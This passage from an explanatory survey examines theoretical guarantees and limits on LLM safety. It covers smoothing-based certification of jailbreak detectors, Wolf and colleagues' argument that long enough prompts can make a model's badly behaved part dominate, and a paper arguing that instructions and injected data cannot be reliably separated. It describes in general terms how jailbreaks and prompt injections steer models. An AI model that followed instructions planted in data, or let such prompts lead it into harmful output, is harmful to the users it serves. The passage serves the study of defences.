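where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, this is 2.33σ. Covering a change of 0.5, which might be the distance between two words' vectors, would need σ = 0.215. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the noise added to each token would then have a length of about 14, or 28 times the change it protects against. The detector would have to recognise harmful requests through that noise.

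Certifying a detector also guarantees nothing about the model's own replies. To certify circuit breakers or the triplet defence, the vote would have to use a judge's labels of complete replies. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* explains how to certify outputs this way but describes this as difficult in practice, and its experiments certify only detectors.

### Wolf and colleagues' limit on alignment

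Some theorists argue that a guarantee against attacks of every size is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

Safety training makes the weight w small. But a prompt s changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the way that best fits what it has already read. After the prompt, the odds of the badly behaved part are

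w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of P₋ raises the log-odds of the badly behaved part by more than some fixed β on average. A long enough prompt can then make that part dominate, however small w is. If w is one in a million and β is 1, about 14 such sentences bring the odds to even. If w is a million times smaller, the prompt only needs to be twice as long, at about 28 sentences.

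They prove similar results for models with a protective system prompt and for systems that choose the best of several replies. In experiments on LLaMA models, prompts built according to the theory produced the unwanted behaviour. They also saw preliminary signs that safety training makes the two parts easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed for an attack.

The theorem requires w to be positive, and softmax never gives any token zero probability. But it also requires P₋ to be badly behaved on average and to stay distinguishable over prompts of any length. Real models have a maximum prompt length, so the necessary prompt might not fit if w is small enough. Training might also leave the model with no part that fits the description of P₋, for example by teaching it to answer every long harmful prompt with nonsense.

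Wolf and colleagues leave out methods that inject vectors into a model's activations while it runs. Circuit breakers and the triplet defence instead change the weights once, so the theorem would apply to the resulting model if its text distribution met the assumptions, but nobody has shown that it does.

The theorem doesn't conflict with certificates that cover only attacks of limited size, because a system can withstand every replacement of two tokens and still fail on a long prompt.

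### The inseparability argument

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026), Pant, Lohani and Kumar made a different argument, mainly about prompt injection. In such an attack, the model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat as data, such as a web page.

Semantic-faithful control requires that two inputs with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about refusing, using tools or writing to memory, however the text is encoded. The argument that training can't guarantee this has three steps.

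1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text share the same token vectors. If the distributions of their representations overlap, no classifier can always tell from a representation which source it came from. With equal numbers of each, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.
2. Attention mixes untrusted text into the states that determine the model's decisions.
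3. A request can be encoded in endlessly many ways, but training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on those doesn't imply correct behaviour on the rest.

The overlap in the first step is certain for the token vectors, because a word has the same vector wherever it appears. For the deeper layers it is an assumption, which Pant and colleagues support with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. The two kinds of text were only partly separated in every layer they tested.

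Pant and colleagues argue that the position and role information models already receive doesn't reliably identify a token's source, because position gives only the token's location and an attacker can forge role markers made of ordinary tokens. They exclude architectures that enforce the separation, such as those with a tag that users can't write, separate encoders, or an outside program that authorises actions. They cite ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example.

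The third step shows that passing finitely many tests doesn't guarantee the property. The proof then concludes that the property fails, which doesn't follow. A model that refuses everything makes the same decision for every encoding, so it has the property while meeting all the theorem's premises. The argument also doesn't rule out proofs based on a model's weights. With smoothing, a developer can draw conclusions about untested prompts from finitely many runs, because the developer knows exactly how the random copies are made.

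The property is also stricter than safety requires. A model that refuses one encoding 99.9% of the time and another 99.8% of the time violates the property but is hardly unsafe. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two models, the wording of the replies changed, but both models refused every harmful instruction.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent ordinary jailbreaks. In these attacks the user writes the harmful request directly, so the text is already identified as untrusted, and the system must still either answer or refuse.
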